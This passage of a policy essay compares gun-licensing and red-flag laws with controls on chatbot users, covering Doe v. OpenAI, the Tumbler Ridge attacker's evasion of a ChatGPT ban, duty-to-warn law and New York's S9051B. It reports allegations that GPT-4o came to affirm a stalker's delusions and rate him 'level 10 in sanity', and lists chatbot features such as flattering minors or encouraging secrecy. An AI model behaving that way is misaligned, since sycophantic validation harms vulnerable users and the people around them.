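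The best-known study, *State handgun purchase age minimums in the US and adolescent suicide rates* (Raifman, Larson and colleagues, 2020), compared 46 states whose age limits did not change between 2001 and 2017. It separately examined states that changed their limits, such as Missouri and South Carolina, which lowered theirs. Suicide among people aged 18 to 20 was 18 per cent lower where the minimum was 21, according to the news digest *Raising Minimum Age For Handgun Purchases May Result In Fewer Suicides*. The researchers estimate that raising the minimum to 21 in the 33 states where it is 18 would prevent hundreds of suicides a year.

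The effect of minimum ages on total suicides is less certain. BMJ's *Age restrictions could save hundreds of young lives every year* acknowledges that a study of 1976 to 2001 found fewer gun suicides at these ages but no fall in suicides overall. Napoletano reports that RAND found supportive evidence, its top grade, that minimum ages above the federal one reduce gun suicides among young people, but only limited evidence that they reduce total suicides among young adults.

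A licence may prevent more gun suicides among young adults than an age limit. In a 2024 model by Fridel and colleagues, described in Public Health Post's *A Law for Life*, a minimum age alone cuts these suicides by 12 per cent, or about two deaths a year in a typical state, while a licence alone cuts them by 39 per cent, or about six. States with both laws have 33 per cent fewer of these suicides than states with only a minimum age. Combining the 12 and 33 per cent reductions gives about 41 per cent for both laws together, so an age limit adds almost nothing where a licence exists. These are model predictions, and 39 per cent is near the top of the range of estimates for Connecticut, so the comparison between the laws is more useful than the exact figures.

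### Two studies from 2026

JAMA Network Open published two similar studies of state gun laws and suicide in 2026. The April study, by Maple Goh and colleagues, covers six laws. Psychiatric News reports on it in *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry*. De Sousa Lima Azevedo and Siegel (2026) cover eight laws in the August study, *State Gun Laws and County-Level Firearm-Related Suicide Rates*. Shaw (2026), in *Firearm Law Combinations Linked to Fewer County Suicides*, dates that study to August 18.

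| Difference in gun suicide rate | Goh and colleagues | De Sousa Lima Azevedo and Siegel |
|---|---|---|
| Data | States, 1981–2024 | 637 counties, 2000–2023 |
| Handgun purchase licence | 7% lower | 6.7% lower |
| Minimum age | No clear link | 9.2% lower (age 21, handguns) |
| Red-flag law | No clear link | 9.1% lower (police petitions) |
| Waiting period | 13% lower | No clear link |
| Licence to carry a concealed gun | 9% lower | No clear link |

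The county study also found that rates were 13.5 per cent lower where states barred people with violent misdemeanours from having guns, and 8.3 per cent lower where states had laws to keep guns from children.

The two studies agree closely on purchase licences, which is encouraging, although both use American death statistics for many of the same years. They disagree on the other four laws in the table, so results like these must depend heavily on the choice of laws, years and places.

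The red-flag estimate probably reflects something else about the states that pass these laws, and the licence estimate may have the same problem. In a state with 500 gun suicides a year, a fall of 9.1 per cent is about 45 deaths. At one death averted for every 17 to 24 orders, that would take roughly 800 to 1,100 orders a year, more than most states with these laws issue. The county sample also covers 74 per cent of the population but only about a fifth of counties, so it leaves out most rural areas.

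### The nearest things to a chatbot licence

Governments can license the people who use a product or the companies that supply it. US gun law does both, requiring a federal licence for dealers and, in some states, a licence for buyers. Most discussion of AI licensing concerns suppliers. In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that an agency license the developers of the most powerful models. A developer licence could change the product for everyone by setting safety standards, without identifying any users.

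The closest existing equivalent to a user licence is identity-verified access to risky capabilities. Since 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before using some of its advanced models through its programming interface. In 2026 it added a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, which gives fewer refusals to people who do defensive security work and verify their identity. The company runs these schemes, rather than a state, and nobody needs to join them for ordinary conversations. They are meant to prevent misuse by capable people rather than harm to vulnerable ones.

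Unlike gun licensing laws, the New York and California laws on companion chatbots do not make adults apply for permission to use one, and neither do the model bills from EPIC and EPPC. Age limits, which a later section covers, are the closest legislators have come to a licence.

### What would a chatbot licence screen for?

A gun licence depends on a list of disqualifying facts that legislatures have agreed on and that courts, police and hospitals record. There is no agreed list for chatbots. A stalking conviction would be relevant to a case like *Doe v. OpenAI*, but it would not identify someone at risk of suicide or delusions. A psychiatric commitment is a poor predictor even of gun violence, and few people with a serious mental illness have been committed. A past suicide attempt is more directly related to suicide, but it appears only in medical records, if anywhere, and using it to restrict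 access would give people a strong reason to hide it.

Dependence on a chatbot would be even harder to assess, because a new user has no history of use to judge. Missouri's rule on habitual intoxication shows that a licence can include a judgement about a person's habits, but it relied on a sheriff who might know the applicant.

A chatbot licence would also lack the personal contact that Siegel thinks makes gun licences effective, because there would be too many applicants. If a chatbot had 100 million users and an official spent ten minutes on each application, one round of licensing would occupy more than 8,000 officials for a year. In practice, a computer would make nearly all the decisions.

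Screening works better when applicants have to show a good reason for access rather than a clean record. Trusted access for cybersecurity works this way, and applicants also had to give a reason on Missouri's form. A security researcher can document a job, but someone who wants help with homework or company at night has nothing comparable to prove, and refusing them would often do more harm than good.

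### Would delay help?

Delaying a gun purchase prevents deaths because a suicidal crisis can pass before the buyer gets the weapon. People use chatbots every day, and the worst effects seem to build up over time. Sewell Setzer had confided in his companion chatbot for months. A week's wait to open an account would have ended long before the danger arose, and most users would already hold a licence by the time a crisis began.

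A licence that expired every 30 days, like Missouri's, would allow repeated checks. But each check would be useful only if somebody looked at what the user had recently said or done, so the licence would in effect be a restriction based on conduct. Enforced breaks during long conversations fit the problem better, and they can apply to everyone without a licence.

Delay could still help with rare and dangerous requests, such as those for advanced hacking tools. It gives the company time to check who is asking and causes legitimate users little inconvenience.

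### Borrowed accounts

A licensed user who shared their password would be making the chatbot equivalent of a straw purchase, in which someone buys a gun for another person. Sharing a password is easier, because it costs nothing, can be done remotely and leaves the lender with full use of the account. The lender would also face much less risk of arrest, unless legislators made sharing a crime, which would be hard to justify when families already share passwords.

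Chatbot companies have one advantage over gun dealers, who rarely see a weapon again after the sale. A company can notice a new device, an unfamiliar location or a sudden change in how the user writes, and ask for a new identity check. This would catch some borrowed accounts, but it would also mean monitoring everyone else more closely.

Verified identity would also make it easier to trace someone who threatened violence, a benefit that applies almost as fully to chatbot licences as to gun licences. But it would end anonymous use for everyone, including people who confide in a chatbot because they don't have to identify themselves. If a state required it, people would also need permission before they could speak or read, which would invite a First Amendment challenge.

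Even then, the licence would work only if every supplier required it. Missouri's law covered private sellers as well as shops. If a chatbot licence applied only to the largest chatbots, unlicensed users could use smaller ones.

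## A court order cutting one man off from ChatGPT

No American authority licenses chatbot users, but in April 2026 a San Francisco judge's order kept one man off ChatGPT. It was reasonable for the order in *Doe v. OpenAI* to keep a suspension that OpenAI had already imposed in place for three weeks. The order would be a poor model for longer bans, because the man was not a party to the case and had no chance to answer.

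### What the filings allege

The plaintiff sued as Jane Doe, and most of the known facts come from her side. She did not have the man's chat logs, so her *Complaint* (2026) relies on reports he sent her, emails he copied to her and his descriptions of his chats. The sworn *Declaration of Jane Doe* (2026) attaches many of the emails.

The man is a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. Doe alleges that after using GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, heavily for months, he came to believe he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. GPT-4o allegedly treated helicopters near his home as evidence of surveillance. After Doe ended their relationship, he used it to produce dozens of psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. One report gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96 per cent and gave her 26 per cent.

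On 28 August 2025 OpenAI deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal the same day and said it would consider no further appeals. The next day it restored the account, told him the deactivation had been incorrect and apologised.

On 13 November Doe reported him to OpenAI as her stalker and asked the company to ban him permanently. OpenAI's support team called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said it could not discuss action against particular users. She says she heard nothing more, and she concluded from his later messages that he still had access.

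The threats then grew worse. In a voicemail on 31 December he warned that she might not walk away "with your legs intact". On 6 January 2026 he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" Less than two weeks later police arrested him, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A criminal court found him incompetent to stand trial and ordered him to a mental health facility. On 8 April the court ordered his release because the state had taken too long to transfer him from jail, and the prosecution ended. Doe sued the next day.

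### Weak points in the account

The emails show that OpenAI banned the man and then reversed the ban, but they do not explain either decision. Doe alleges that a member of the safety team reviewed his chats and judged the ban a mistake. In an email attached to the declaration, the man thanks OpenAI for restoring his account after a "second appeal", although OpenAI's earlier refusal had ruled out another appeal. He guessed that the word "aerosolized" had triggered the flag, which is plausible because one of his files was on the aerosol mechanics of breathing. If he was right, OpenAI had good reason to withdraw the weapons flag, but it may still have been wrong to restore the account, since its policies prohibited harassment and the profiling of individuals.

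The complaint also says the reviewer restored an account containing a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", but the reviewer may never have seen that conversation. Doe's evidence for it is a screenshot the man sent her around 25 September, four weeks after the review, and the complaint elsewhere treats the title as a sign that he grew more dangerous after he got his account back. A second alarming title, "Fetal suffocation calculation", probably refers to his theory that sleep apnea in mothers deprives fetuses of oxygen, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access by Mentally Ill* (2026) suggests.

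It is also unclear how much ChatGPT contributed to his illness. In July 2025 he told Doe by email that he had feared for his life since February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot did not start the fear. But it may well have strengthened his beliefs. He wrote that it used to contradict his medical claims, but after "thousands of hours" of input it accepted them and rated him "level 10 in sanity".

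### What Doe asked for and what the judge ordered

In Doe's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), her lawyers asked the court to make OpenAI do five things:

1. Deny the man access to his account and to every other OpenAI product.
2. Make sure he had not created new accounts.
3. Tell Doe if he tried to use ChatGPT.
4. Warn the police and any other potential victims in his chat logs if OpenAI had reason to think he was a threat.
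5. Preserve his chat logs and account records and hand them to Doe.

Before the hearing, OpenAI's lawyers offered to suspend the man's accounts and take some steps to prevent new ones, but they did not commit to the other requests. According to Bloomberg Government, OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with its reply to Doe's report five months earlier, unless OpenAI meant that it first learned of his release on that date.

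Judge Kahn's order of 13 April required OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May and to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April. Neither Bloomberg Government nor Volokh reports a ruling on new accounts or on warnings to other people. The court was due to consider a longer injunction on 6 May, but both reports date from April and the outcome is unclear.

The complaint also seeks permanent changes to ChatGPT for everyone. One would stop it from producing clinical or diagnostic analyses of identifiable people. This could have prevented the reports about Doe without anyone recognising the man as a stalker. But unless the court worded it carefully, it could also stop ChatGPT from helping a woman work out whether her partner's behaviour fits a pattern of abuse. Another would bar OpenAI from reversing a safety flag without documenting why, which seems easy to follow and sensible after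 what happened in August.

### The case for the order

A California judge deciding whether to grant a temporary restraining order weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial, and how the harm to the plaintiff without the order compares with the harm to the defendant with it. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other.

It is easy to see why Doe won on this test. The harm to her was serious and the danger was immediate. She had obtained an emergency protective order and had twice considered suicide, and the man's release order was five days old. Doe also reports a separate arrest warrant against him for electronic harassment and stalking. Locking one account put almost no burden on OpenAI.

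The order also changed very little, because OpenAI was free to suspend the man and had already done so. For three weeks, the order only stopped OpenAI from lifting the suspension, as it had lifted a ban within a day in August. His emails after that ban, in which he begged for a phone call and said that lives depended on his work, suggest that he would have pressed hard to get back in. An order directed at the man himself might have done less, since it would have relied on the obedience of someone a court had recently found incompetent, while OpenAI could lock the account without his cooperation.

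How much this protected Doe is less clear. ChatGPT let him produce long, official-looking reports faster than he could have written them himself, so losing it probably limited that form of harassment. But he made the most frightening threats by voicemail and text. He also allegedly used ChatGPT to encode a message to her family in Base64, a standard way of turning data into text, but free tools can do the same. According to the complaint, OpenAI had retired GPT-4o in February, so he would have returned to a different model.

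### The free-speech objection

OpenAI's lawyers told the court that *Packingham v. North Carolina* controlled the case. Lester Packingham, a registered sex offender, had posted on Facebook to celebrate the dismissal of a traffic ticket. North Carolina convicted him under a law that barred registered sex offenders from social networking sites open to children. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that the law violated the First Amendment because it blocked far more speech than protecting children required, including access to news, job advertisements and political debate. The Court indicated that a state could ban specific conduct, such as contacting a child.

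OpenAI argued that barring a person from all use of ChatGPT is too broad for the same reason. A user may just want to find information. Most of what this man wrote there, including his theories about breathing, was probably lawful speech, even if mistaken.

But *Packingham* does not settle the case. North Carolina's law applied to every registered offender, including people who had finished their sentences and done nothing wrong online. Kahn's order applied to one man and one company for 23 days, on evidence that he had recently used that company's product to harass someone. The Court's preference for narrower rules is still relevant, because a judge could have barred OpenAI only from letting him generate material about Doe. To enforce that, OpenAI would have had to monitor his chats closely, and he could have written about her without using her name. A full block is more practical for three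 weeks, but before imposing a permanent ban, a judge should have to explain why a narrower order would fail.

Volokh bases his distinction between a company's own ban and a court-ordered one on two Supreme Court cases. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had pressured distributors to stop selling books it considered objectionable. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA accused a New York regulator of pressuring insurers to drop it because of its views. In both, the Court treated government pressure on a private intermediary as a possible First Amendment violation. Volokh also asks whether a judge could order Google to close a person's Gmail account because the person had used it for crime. The comparison is good because many people would see losing their email as a serious penalty.

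In late April, Miller (2026) reported in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* that American courts had not definitively decided whether chatbot conversations are protected speech. Most of that dispute is about whether companies can avoid liability for what their chatbots produce. The man's claim is simpler because he wanted to write and read, which are activities *Packingham* protected.

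A court can restrict the speech of people in jail or under commitment as part of their confinement. That justification was weak by 13 April, because the criminal court had already ordered the man's release. His case also didn't fully fit the kind in which Volokh thinks an emergency ban might be justifiable, because a court had found him incompetent but no court had found that he committed a crime.

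Nobody in the courtroom represented the man. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that Doe's lawyers did not discuss his speech rights. OpenAI did raise them, but it had already suspended him and was defending itself against a claim that it should have done so sooner, so he could not rely on it to argue his side. The legal test also ignores his interests because it compares the harm to the plaintiff with the harm to the defendant, and he was neither, so Doe could argue that complying would impose no burden.

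### Compared with a red-flag order

Since the case was in California, the fairest comparison is with that state's red-flag law.

| | California red-flag order | The order in *Doe* |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The petitioner and the gun owner | Doe and OpenAI |
| Standard for the emergency order | Reasonable cause to think the gun owner is dangerous | A reasonable probability that Doe would win against OpenAI, weighed with the harm to each side |
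| Full hearing | Within 21 days, and the gun owner may attend and answer | After 23 days, between Doe and OpenAI |
| Standard at that hearing | Clear and convincing evidence of danger | Broadly the same as for the emergency order |
| Length | Up to 21 days, then up to five years | 23 days, with a longer injunction possible |
| Enforcement | The gun owner must surrender the guns, and dealers' checks block new purchases | OpenAI must keep the account locked |
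| What the person loses | Guns and the right to buy them | The ChatGPT account and the privacy of the chat logs |

The timing is similar, and both systems routinely allow emergency orders without the person present. The biggest difference is that a red-flag judge must decide whether the gun owner is dangerous, while Kahn had to decide whether Doe would probably win a lawsuit against OpenAI. Doe's application focused on negligence, including the design of GPT-4o and OpenAI's handling of her report. The man's dangerousness was important evidence of the harm she faced, but the test did not require a separate finding about it.

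A gun owner also learns of the order and has a date to contest it. Doe's lawyers had to notify OpenAI's lawyers but not the man. He could have asked to join the lawsuit, but only if he knew about it and found a lawyer, which would have been difficult for someone so unwell.

The *Doe* order is weaker in one way. OpenAI would risk contempt of court if it unlocked the account, but the man, who is not a party to the case, would apparently break no order by opening an account with a competitor. Licensed gun dealers all consult the same background check database, but chatbot companies share no such database.

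The man's loss is hard to compare with that of someone under a red-flag order. He kept his other means of speaking, and three weeks without ChatGPT is a smaller loss than five years without a gun. But the court also gave his chat logs to Doe's lawyers, and he had apparently confided in ChatGPT more than in any person. A red-flag order does not give the petitioner a record of the respondent's private thoughts. Doe had a strong reason to want the logs, since they might have shown whether he planned to attack her. The judge could have met that need by reading them first and releasing only the parts about her or about violence.

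A judge asked to extend such an order should have the user notified, appoint a lawyer if the user is too ill to take part, and require clear evidence that access to the chatbot would put someone in danger. These steps would not delay emergency protection, because they would apply only at the later hearing.

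## The Tumbler Ridge attacker's suspended account

Ten months before the order in *Doe v. OpenAI*, OpenAI suspended another user on its own authority. Its staff debated telling the police, but the company decided not to. The user got around the suspension by opening a second account, and in February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

### What OpenAI knew and decided

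On 10 February the 18-year-old attacker killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

OpenAI's fullest explanation is a letter that O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, sent to Canada's AI minister 16 days later. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

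Some of OpenAI's safety staff wanted to alert the police, the Wall Street Journal reported (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, 2026). The British Columbian government alleges in a lawsuit that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them (Bot Mutiny, *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, and no court has tested it. Soon after the attack, OpenAI confirmed that staff had considered a referral to the police (CP24, *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026).

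Better detection would not have changed the decision not to call the police, whoever made it. The software found the right person, and people reviewed what it found. The threshold for calling the police was too high for this case. OpenAI has more or less conceded this, since O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today under its revised criteria.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started refining its criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, and so before the attack. If the looser criteria were in force by then, OpenAI might have referred this account to the police in time by rechecking accounts it had already banned for violence. O'Leary does not mention a recheck.

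### The second account

OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account. The company found that account only after the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had named the attacker, as paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported. OpenAI then gave the account to investigators.

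The attacker was still using ChatGPT on the day of the shooting, according to a Mother Jones investigation that Vennavally-Rao describes. OpenAI declined to tell the magazine's reporter whether its systems had ever flagged the attacker's second account. Either somebody failed to act on a second warning, or the company's monitoring missed a user it had already judged dangerous enough to ban.

The ban kept her off ChatGPT for about seven months at most, though the exact length is unclear. It may also have done some harm, because a ban without a referral lets the user know that the company has noticed something but alerts nobody else.

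*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports British Columbia's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, though nobody can know what would have happened. Police might have spoken to the attacker and her family and asked about guns. But the attack came more than seven months after the ban, so a single visit might not have been enough. The call was still worth making, because it would have taken OpenAI very little effort and the police could have learned things the company had no way of finding out.

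### *Tarasoff* and the duty to warn

The lawsuits over the shooting raise the question of whether someone who learns in confidence that a person may be violent must act. American courts have answered it for therapists but not for AI companies.

The leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a university hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors concluded that he should be confined and notified the campus police, who found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. He then killed her, and her parents sued. The California Supreme Court held that once therapists determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, they must use reasonable care to protect that person.

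*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that California wrote therapists' duty to protect potential victims into statute in 1985. Since a 2013 amendment, therapists can meet it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Twenty-nine states now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 allow them to do so, and four do not recognise the duty in any form. Courts also differ on whom the duty protects. Some ask whether the harm was foreseeable, and others require a closer link between the danger and a particular victim.

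In *Tarasoff*, the doctors called the police and their patient still killed Tatiana Tarasoff, so the case is an awkward precedent for the claim that one phone call would have been enough.

#### The case for extending it

Lior argues that the principle behind *Tarasoff* can extend to new relationships. A therapist must act because of special knowledge about a person for whom the therapist has some responsibility, and an AI company can have similar knowledge about a user. The duty also demands more of a therapist, who must break a professional promise of confidentiality, than of an AI company, which has made weaker promises.

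A claim based on a duty to warn also has a practical advantage for plaintiffs, because it is about what the company's staff knew and did. Someone who sues over a defective product has to show what was wrong with the design, which is difficult when even the developers can't fully explain a model's output.

The confidentiality argument is the weakest of these. Lior is probably right about the law. In December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. But people confide in chatbots whether or not the law protects them, and they may expect or need more privacy than it provides.

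#### The case against

Lior also points out that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and that a moderator reading chat logs has less training and has never met the user. A therapist sees a limited number of patients, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write about violence for harmless reasons. A broad duty would therefore produce many false alarms.

It could also lead companies to read far more private conversations than they do now. The Fourth Amendment limits only government searches, but a company that searches its users' chats because the law requires it may count as a government agent.

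The opposite danger is that a company stops reviewing chats so that it can't be blamed for failing to report what it never saw. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defense. That seems likely in an extreme case, but a company that just reviewed fewer chats would be hard to catch.

#### A narrow version

A duty limited to what employees have read would avoid much of this. If a reviewer read the conversations and concluded that the user posed a serious danger to others, the company would have to tell the police, but it would not have to search for such users. American law already has a similar rule for child sexual abuse material, which online services must report when they find it but don't have to search for.

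*Gavalas v. Google*, a suit filed in March 2026, shows the limits of such a duty. A father alleges that Google's Gemini encouraged his son Jonathan to kill himself. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged Jonathan's account 38 times in five weeks, but Google never restricted it. Lior thinks the flags could support a duty to protect users from themselves, perhaps by contacting someone the user has named in advance. Under the narrow rule, Google would have had a duty only if an employee had read the flagged chats and the duty covered suicide.

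The Tumbler Ridge case fits the narrow rule better, but it also shows why imminence is the hardest part to settle. OpenAI was looking for an imminent plan, and the attack was more than seven months away, so even a reviewer who had predicted it correctly would have found that the danger was not imminent. Dropping that condition would catch cases like this one, but it would also mean reporting many more people who would never have hurt anyone.

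In a separate suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument will be harder to make over Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's staff had discussed going to the police.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI no longer expects a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before making a referral. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary also promised a direct line to Canadian police, which ministers had requested, and better detection of banned users who return. Altman apologised to the town in the spring for not alerting the police. The changes are sensible, but they are company policy, which OpenAI can change at any time.

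On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell whether its new criteria have had any effect. OpenAI also didn't break the figure down, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

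OpenAI still appears to refer only a tiny share of its users. Even if ChatGPT had only 200 million users, 200 referrals in three months would be one per million. In 2025, New York had about 70 red-flag petitions per million residents per quarter, and Hawaii, with the lowest rate in the country, had just under one. The comparison is loose, because a referral is a tip and a petition is a court filing, and most dangerous people probably never reveal their intentions to a chatbot.

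OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). To be useful, the report would need to show how many accounts reviewers examined, how many they banned without referring them to the police, and what the police did with the referrals. The last item is the most important and the hardest to get, since police may not tell the company what happened.

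The October announcement also included restrictions short of a ban. When recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse, and it will be able to end conversations that fixate on violence. This may work better than a ban in some cases, because users who keep their accounts have less reason to open new ones and the company can still see if they get worse. New limits on information about past mass attacks apply to every user.

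### The Canadian response

Federal ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting two weeks after the attack. British Columbia has been more confrontational. In September its attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

The province's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June, after OpenAI failed to provide information about its policies and its dealings with the attacker. In September, the commissioner ordered the company to produce documents, and OpenAI has asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The investigation covers how ChatGPT used personal information, including whether its responses could influence behaviour.

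Victims and their families have filed dozens of negligence suits in California. Thirty witnesses to the shooting also sued around the start of September. Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit on 21 September, seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

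OpenAI has asked a U.S. court to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Its lawyers say the shooting involves the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The location could matter a good deal because *Tarasoff* does not bind Canadian courts. OpenAI may also argue later that these institutions could have prevented the attack.

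Sharma said in September that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat logs with the province (Weichel (2026), *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On 3 December Judge Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the logs secret and ordered their release on 8 December, except for narrow redactions and material on weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press (2026), *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). Corley said a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".

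### Why a suspension is not a red-flag order

As that description shows, a suspension only closes an account. A company can do this within minutes without having to prove anything, and the user can usually appeal only to the company.

| | Company suspension | Referral to police | Red-flag order (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company | The company, then the police | A judge |
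| Evidence needed | Whatever the company's rules require | Whatever the company's criteria require | Reasonable cause at first, then clear and convincing evidence |
| The person's chance to answer | An appeal to the company | Any police interview | A court hearing within 21 days |
| Direct effect | Closes one account | May lead to a visit, an investigation or nothing | Bars the person from having or buying guns |
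| Route to care | None | Possible, if the police take the person to hospital | Possible, often at the time the police serve the order |

The speed of a suspension is an advantage when the account itself is doing the harm, as when someone uses a chatbot to harass a former partner. It helps much less when the account is mainly evidence of a danger elsewhere. A one-year gun order made in June 2025 would still have been in force on the day of the Tumbler Ridge attack, while a six-month order, the limit in Vermont, would have expired. Neither order would have been certain to prevent the attack, but either would have given the police a reason to look for guns.

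A referral from an AI company could give the police the evidence to petition for a red-flag order, which they can do in nearly every state with such a law. Unlike a company's ban, this process would give the person a hearing and have a judge decide whether they were dangerous. For that to happen, a company that bans someone for threatening violence has to decide separately whether to call the police, and write down its reasons if it doesn't.

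## Age limits on chatbots in New York, California and elsewhere

An age limit requires only one fact about each user, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had to guess what the Tumbler Ridge attacker might do. California and New York enacted age rules for chatbots in September and October 2026. Both states let people under 18 use chatbots but restrict how the chatbots may behave with them, and both push companies to treat users as minors until a check shows otherwise. The laws therefore combine a product change with a user-level restriction, and adults bear part of the burden.

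### New York's S9051B

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text that the legislature passed, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as well as companion apps. It exempts businesses' internal tools and chatbots that can only do customer service, research or technical help, so a homework helper that will also discuss a break-up is covered.

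A company may not give a minor a chatbot that does any of the following:

1. suggests that it is human or alive or feels human emotions, even as a fictional character
2. implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
3. presents personal opinions or makes emotional appeals
4. flatters the user
5. raises the user's emotions unprompted
6. uses health or personal details that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session
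7. deceives minors about being a machine without feelings
8. simulates companionship in other ways that the attorney general may specify
9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse
10. encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from adults and professionals
11. puts keeping the user engaged ahead of its safety guardrails
12. produces sexually explicit material

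Few people would defend a chatbot that does the last four, but the bans on the first six are harder to apply. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson, or tells a student that an essay is brilliant, might break the law.

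The memory rule could also do harm. Hochul presented it as a way to stop chatbots from keeping sensitive information about minors' health, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. But if a teenager mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, the rule bars the chatbot from using that on Tuesday, even to notice that the teenager is getting worse. The rule has no exception for safety, though New York's earlier chatbot law still requires a crisis protocol.

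#### Users whose age nobody has checked

The law protects minors whom the company actually knows to be under 18. A company can't avoid the law by not asking users' ages, because it may not offer any of the twelve features unless it has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. An adult who hasn't been checked therefore gets the version for minors.

*S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo against an earlier version of the bill from the Business Council, a New York business group, objects that the age-check mandate contradicts the "actual knowledge" standard. The provisions do fit together awkwardly, because a company might argue that it owes nothing to users whose age it doesn't know, which would leave the requirement to check without a purpose.

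#### Age checks, deletion and penalties

The law uses the age-check rules made under the SAFE for Kids Act, New York's 2024 law on personalised social media feeds. *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, describes three kinds of method. Age estimation uses a physical or behavioural characteristic, as in a selfie or voice recording. Age inference uses other verified information, such as account activity, and age verification uses official identification or records. An accredited outside body must test and certify each method every year. A method may wrongly classify no more than 1 per cent of children aged 8 to 13 as adults, and this limit rises with age to 15 per cent for 17-year-olds.

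Those rules start on 25 January 2027, more than three weeks after the chatbot law. Until then, and whenever the rules are not in force, the chatbot law requires companies to check age using a reasonable method that guards against evasion. They may accept a user's word only if the user claims to be a minor. They must offer more than one method, including at least one that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the information they collect immediately after trying to determine the user's age, unless another law requires them to keep it.

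The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages, repayment of profits and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each flattering message to a minor counted, 100,000 messages could bring a penalty of $2.5 billion. No court is likely to go that far, but the uncertainty gives companies a reason to be cautious. The attorney general's office helped write the law it will enforce, according to *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from Common Sense Media, a child-safety group that supported the bill.

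### California's Adam's Law

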